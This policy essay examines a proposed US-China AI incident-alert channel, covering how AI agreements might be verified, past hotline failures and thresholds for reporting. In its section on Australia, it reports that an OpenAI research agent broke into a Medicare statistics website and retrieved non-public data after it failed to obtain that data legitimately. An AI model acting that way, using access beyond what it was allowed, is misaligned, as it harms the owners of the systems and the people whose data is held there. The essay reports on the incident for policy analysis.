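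Each government would also have to trust the chips. Chinese officials already worry about backdoors in Nvidia's products. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips because they were developing their own, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If those companies succeed, the US government would have to trust security features that a Chinese company had designed.

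Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, but they work only if people can speak safely. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own state. A Chinese engineer would have to trust that protection, and the government offering it could withdraw it.

Intelligence is the only one of the six methods that works entirely from outside the country being monitored, as the Korean and Japanese stations did with CFC-11. It is also the most hostile, and a government that catches a violation this way may be unable to prove it to others without exposing its source.

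### Crude inspections now or discreet ones later

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often replace technical methods that do not exist yet, which bears directly on closed states. Inspectors could start visiting data centres at once, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

A problem with counting the chips in a Chinese data centre is that the count could expose smuggled Nvidia chips. A more discreet method would verify each chip's rough location by measuring how quickly it responds to signals from servers around the world. Nobody would need to enter the building, but a government that extracted a chip's secret key could make that chip appear to be somewhere else.

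Scher and Thiergart compare several ways to confirm that a data centre is not secretly training a large model:

- **Repeating the work.** Inspectors run part of the declared work again in a data centre that both sides trust. No such data centre exists.
- **Slowing the connections.** Inspectors let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The group can still answer users' questions but cannot usefully join a large training run. This needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to code, but inspectors must be able to enter and watch the site.
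- **Adding a guard processor.** A secure processor beside each AI chip compares its memory with the declared work, inside a case that might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

They conclude that governments could probably verify many AI agreements even at short notice, if they had the political will. But most of the methods they reviewed need years of development. The methods available now require the most openness, and those that would best suit a secretive government are the least ready.

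Progress in AI could also make inspection harder. As training becomes more efficient, or developers learn to spread it across many small sites, inspectors would have to watch more sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that even a site with 5,000 chips might matter if developers could link it with others for a covert training run.

### Confirming a single test

Confirming that a company tested a model before release is easier than monitoring everything it does. Scher and Thiergart describe the main ingredient, a sealed area inside a chip called a trusted execution environment. It runs only code that both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's secrets. A check on the testing promise might use it like this:

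1. The two governments agree on the test code.
2. The company loads its model into the sealed area and runs the test.
3. The chip issues a signed result, with a digital fingerprint of the model's weights.
4. When the company releases the model, inspectors confirm that its fingerprint matches the one on the result.

The last step would often be easier in China. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and calculate its fingerprint, whereas Chinese inspectors would need access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's computers to be sure which model was running there. On this point the American companies would have to become more open than many of their Chinese rivals.

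Current chips may not be secure enough to keep out a national intelligence agency, so either government might still fear theft or a forged result. The science of evaluation is also young, so even a perfect fingerprint would not prove that the agreed test was good.

Beijing would have to consent to nearly all of this, and its willingness might vary over time. Vaynman argues in a book summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leadership or social unrest, can make agreements between adversaries possible. If she is right, the eventual succession to Xi could make a new agreement possible while also putting his earlier promises at risk.

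### What the incident channel asks for

The incident channel avoids most of these problems because it involves no inspection. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misunderstand each other, because it has no means of verification or enforcement and would not limit either country's AI. Bessent described a similar purpose after the New York talks, saying he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

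Some warnings are also easy for the recipient to check. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had entered a Chinese power company's network, the company could look for traces of it. Beijing would find it much harder to check a report that a model had briefly escaped inside an American laboratory.

The two sides have described the channel differently. In October, Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to Chinese state television, listed what the governments should settle. Bessent's November remarks, as reported by EconoTimes, were much less detailed.

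| Question | Yuyuan Tantian, October | Bessent, November |
|---|---|---|
| What must a government report? | Models that escape or go out of control; categories still to be agreed | A "serious" incident involving its own models |
| How quickly? | Within a deadline still to be agreed | Swiftly |
| What information must it share? | Still to be agreed | Not specified |
| What if it does not report? | There should be consequences | Not specified |
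| Who sends the warning? | Not specified | Not specified |

The Chinese list is closer to a binding system than what Bessent described. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without reports the two countries would have no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. It also says they should define what counts as a major risk before they negotiate anything more complicated.

But Yuyuan Tantian does not speak for the Chinese government, and strict reporting may appeal to China partly because the best-known accidents of 2026 happened at American companies. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss about AI?") says the main unsettled question is who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security. It says China insists on equal treatment and does not want Washington to set the threshold alone.

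### An OpenAI agent in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which show how slowly news of an AI accident can travel even between friendly democracies.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

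By 12 August OpenAI's security team had found the incident while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI waited another four weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, on 10 September at 2:42 a.m. Australian time. In the email, OpenAI explained how the model had made the server carry out its instructions without a password, and said it had found no sign that the model had accessed patients' records.

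The email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the country's cybersecurity coordinator and its AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the delay unacceptable but said the effects were relatively minor because the data were aggregated statistics. Xinhua, China's state news agency, carried the story on 24 September, while Xi was in Washington.

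A hotline between governments could not have shortened the longest delays. OpenAI apparently did not notice the break-in for the first 54 days, and for the next 29 it knew but did not tell the agency. Federal law does not generally require a company to report such an accident to Washington, and California's definition of an incident probably did not cover this one, since nobody was hurt. If the website had been Chinese, the American official on duty could not have sent a warning until OpenAI reported the break-in.

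The usual model for an incident-alert channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The centers exchange messages about arms control agreements day and night. The two governments already had the information they needed to report because they owned the missiles, whereas information about AI is held by companies. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) sees this as the model's main weakness and considers a similar line pointless unless governments also regulate the companies.

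A staffed channel would still have helped with the final steps. OpenAI's warning would not have sat unread in a public inbox, and someone would have known whom to call in the prime minister's office.

### The same accident at a Chinese laboratory

The table compares what happened in Australia with what might happen if an agent at a laboratory in Hangzhou broke into an American health agency's website in the same way. The Chinese times are rough guesses, based on reporting rules and earlier emergencies.

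| Step | OpenAI and Australia | Hypothetical Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notices | Within 54 days | Days to months |
| The developer tells its own government | No clear federal duty | Hours if the reporting rules apply; otherwise perhaps never |
| Officials agree to warn the other country | Not required | Days to weeks, or never |
| The foreign agency receives a warning | 29 days after OpenAI recorded the incident | Within hours of approval, if someone staffs the channel |
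| The foreign agency confirms the problem | 5 days | Probably similar |
| The foreign leader's office learns | 9 days after the email | Hours, if the channel leads there |

The laboratory's engineers and security staff would be the first to learn of the incident. They might take as long as OpenAI did to discover it, because they too would have to search huge numbers of automated runs. The managers could then argue that the four-hour reporting rule did not apply, since the agent had damaged nothing on the company's own network.

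OpenAI sent the details to Services Australia, but the 2021 rules on software flaws would stop the laboratory from doing the same with the American agency unless the agency had written the software itself. The secrecy laws would give the laboratory another reason to wait.

A report to the CAC's provincial office would still have to reach Beijing and then whichever ministry ran the channel. That ministry could not overrule the security services if they wanted to keep the flaw secret, so in practice He Lifeng or someone more senior might have to approve the message.

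Judging by earlier emergencies, China's alert could be delayed by anywhere from a week, as with COVID-19, to nearly two months, as with SARS. China might respond faster to an escaped model because the model could still be doing damage. But a Chinese leader who wanted to stay silent would face little domestic pressure to speak. In Australia, by contrast, the government released the documents after a senator asked for them.

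American secrecy can cause the same problem. Huxiu relays a CNN report that an American military analyst used an AI chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's output wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft took off to support a boarding operation, but commanders cancelled it after a senior analyst rejected the finding.

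CNN made the case public on 18 September, citing four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Huxiu suggests that the near miss prompted the agreement on the channel, but its only evidence is that the New York talks took place two days after the report. The two governments had already been discussing AI talks since May. Military accidents of this kind are among the most likely to start a conflict, and neither government has said that the channel would cover them.

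### When Beijing did not answer

Some accidents would leave much less time than the Medicare breach did. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts in both countries have warned about AI systems that interfere with nuclear command networks or launch military cyber operations. The other government might have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. The experts propose several safeguards, including a hotline for accidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

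China has a poor record of answering calls about incidents. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island with 24 people on board. A direct telephone line had linked the two presidents since 1998, but the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours calling Chinese officials who did not call back. China held the crew for 11 days.

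Most likely, no official wanted to speak before the leaders had agreed on a position. Officials may also have been waiting for reliable information from Hainan. Either reason would also apply after an AI accident, when a ministry might not know what a company's model had done.

In the 2023 balloon crisis, by contrast, Beijing clearly chose not to answer. On 4 February, American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing also had other ways to communicate. On 3 February, its Foreign Ministry had publicly expressed regret and called the balloon a civilian airship blown off course.

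Chinese leaders also use military contacts to send political signals. In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. More than a year later, at Woodside, it agreed to resume high-level military contact. China could stop using an AI line for similar reasons after a new American chip rule or an arms sale to Taiwan.

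Despite central control, calls have worked when both sides arranged them. In October 2020 and January 2021, the top American general, Mark Milley, spoke to his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and assured him that the United States was not about to attack.

These cases also differ slightly from what the new channel would require. In 2001 and 2023, the Americans wanted China to explain itself or talk during a military dispute. An AI alert would require the country that had the accident to call first, before the other side had accused it of anything. China might find that easier than answering angry American officials, but it would also be volunteering bad news.

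### Which incidents should trigger a call

Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries still lack shared criteria for sending an alert and a common understanding of how to respond. According to EconoTimes, he worries that one side could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Suppose an American AI agent enters a Chinese electricity company's network and leaves without doing damage. Washington might think the incident too minor to report. If Chinese engineers found traces of the agent, Beijing could take Washington's silence as a sign that the intrusion was deliberate. An incident-alert channel might even make things worse, because Chinese officials would expect a warning about any accident.

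A very low threshold would produce too many alerts. Huxiu cites a count by CLTR, a British research group, of 1,664 incidents by August in which AI went out of control, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. Most were presumably too small to concern another government, and officials who received that many alerts would soon stop reading them carefully.

The governments could start with a simple rule, such as reporting any model that accidentally enters a network in the other country. But both countries spy on each other's networks and will continue to, so they would exempt deliberate operations from the rule. Any unreported intrusion could then be espionage, and a government caught spying could claim that a model had escaped.

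Supporters of the channel reply that the two governments can develop the details as they use it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) urges Washington and Beijing to build a habit of talking before they need it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared cybersecurity weaknesses and on agreed procedures for communicating in a crisis. Al-Sayed adds that short messages in a standard format could make each government work out technical and organisational questions that it might otherwise ignore.

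The two sides could begin by sending daily test messages and practising on accidents that are already public. The Medicare breach would be a good exercise because officials could go through the dates and decide when each side should have sent a message, and to whom. Such exercises would reveal no new secrets and would quickly show whether anyone on either side was answering.

Regular contact alone would not give junior officials permission to report a real accident. Xi and Trump could give it by deciding in advance which incidents duty officers must report without asking. Arms control agreements did something similar for the American and Soviet centres by specifying many of the messages they had to send. No such agreement covers the AI channel, so a Chinese duty officer would probably have to ask for approval each time, while an American one might still be waiting to hear from the company.
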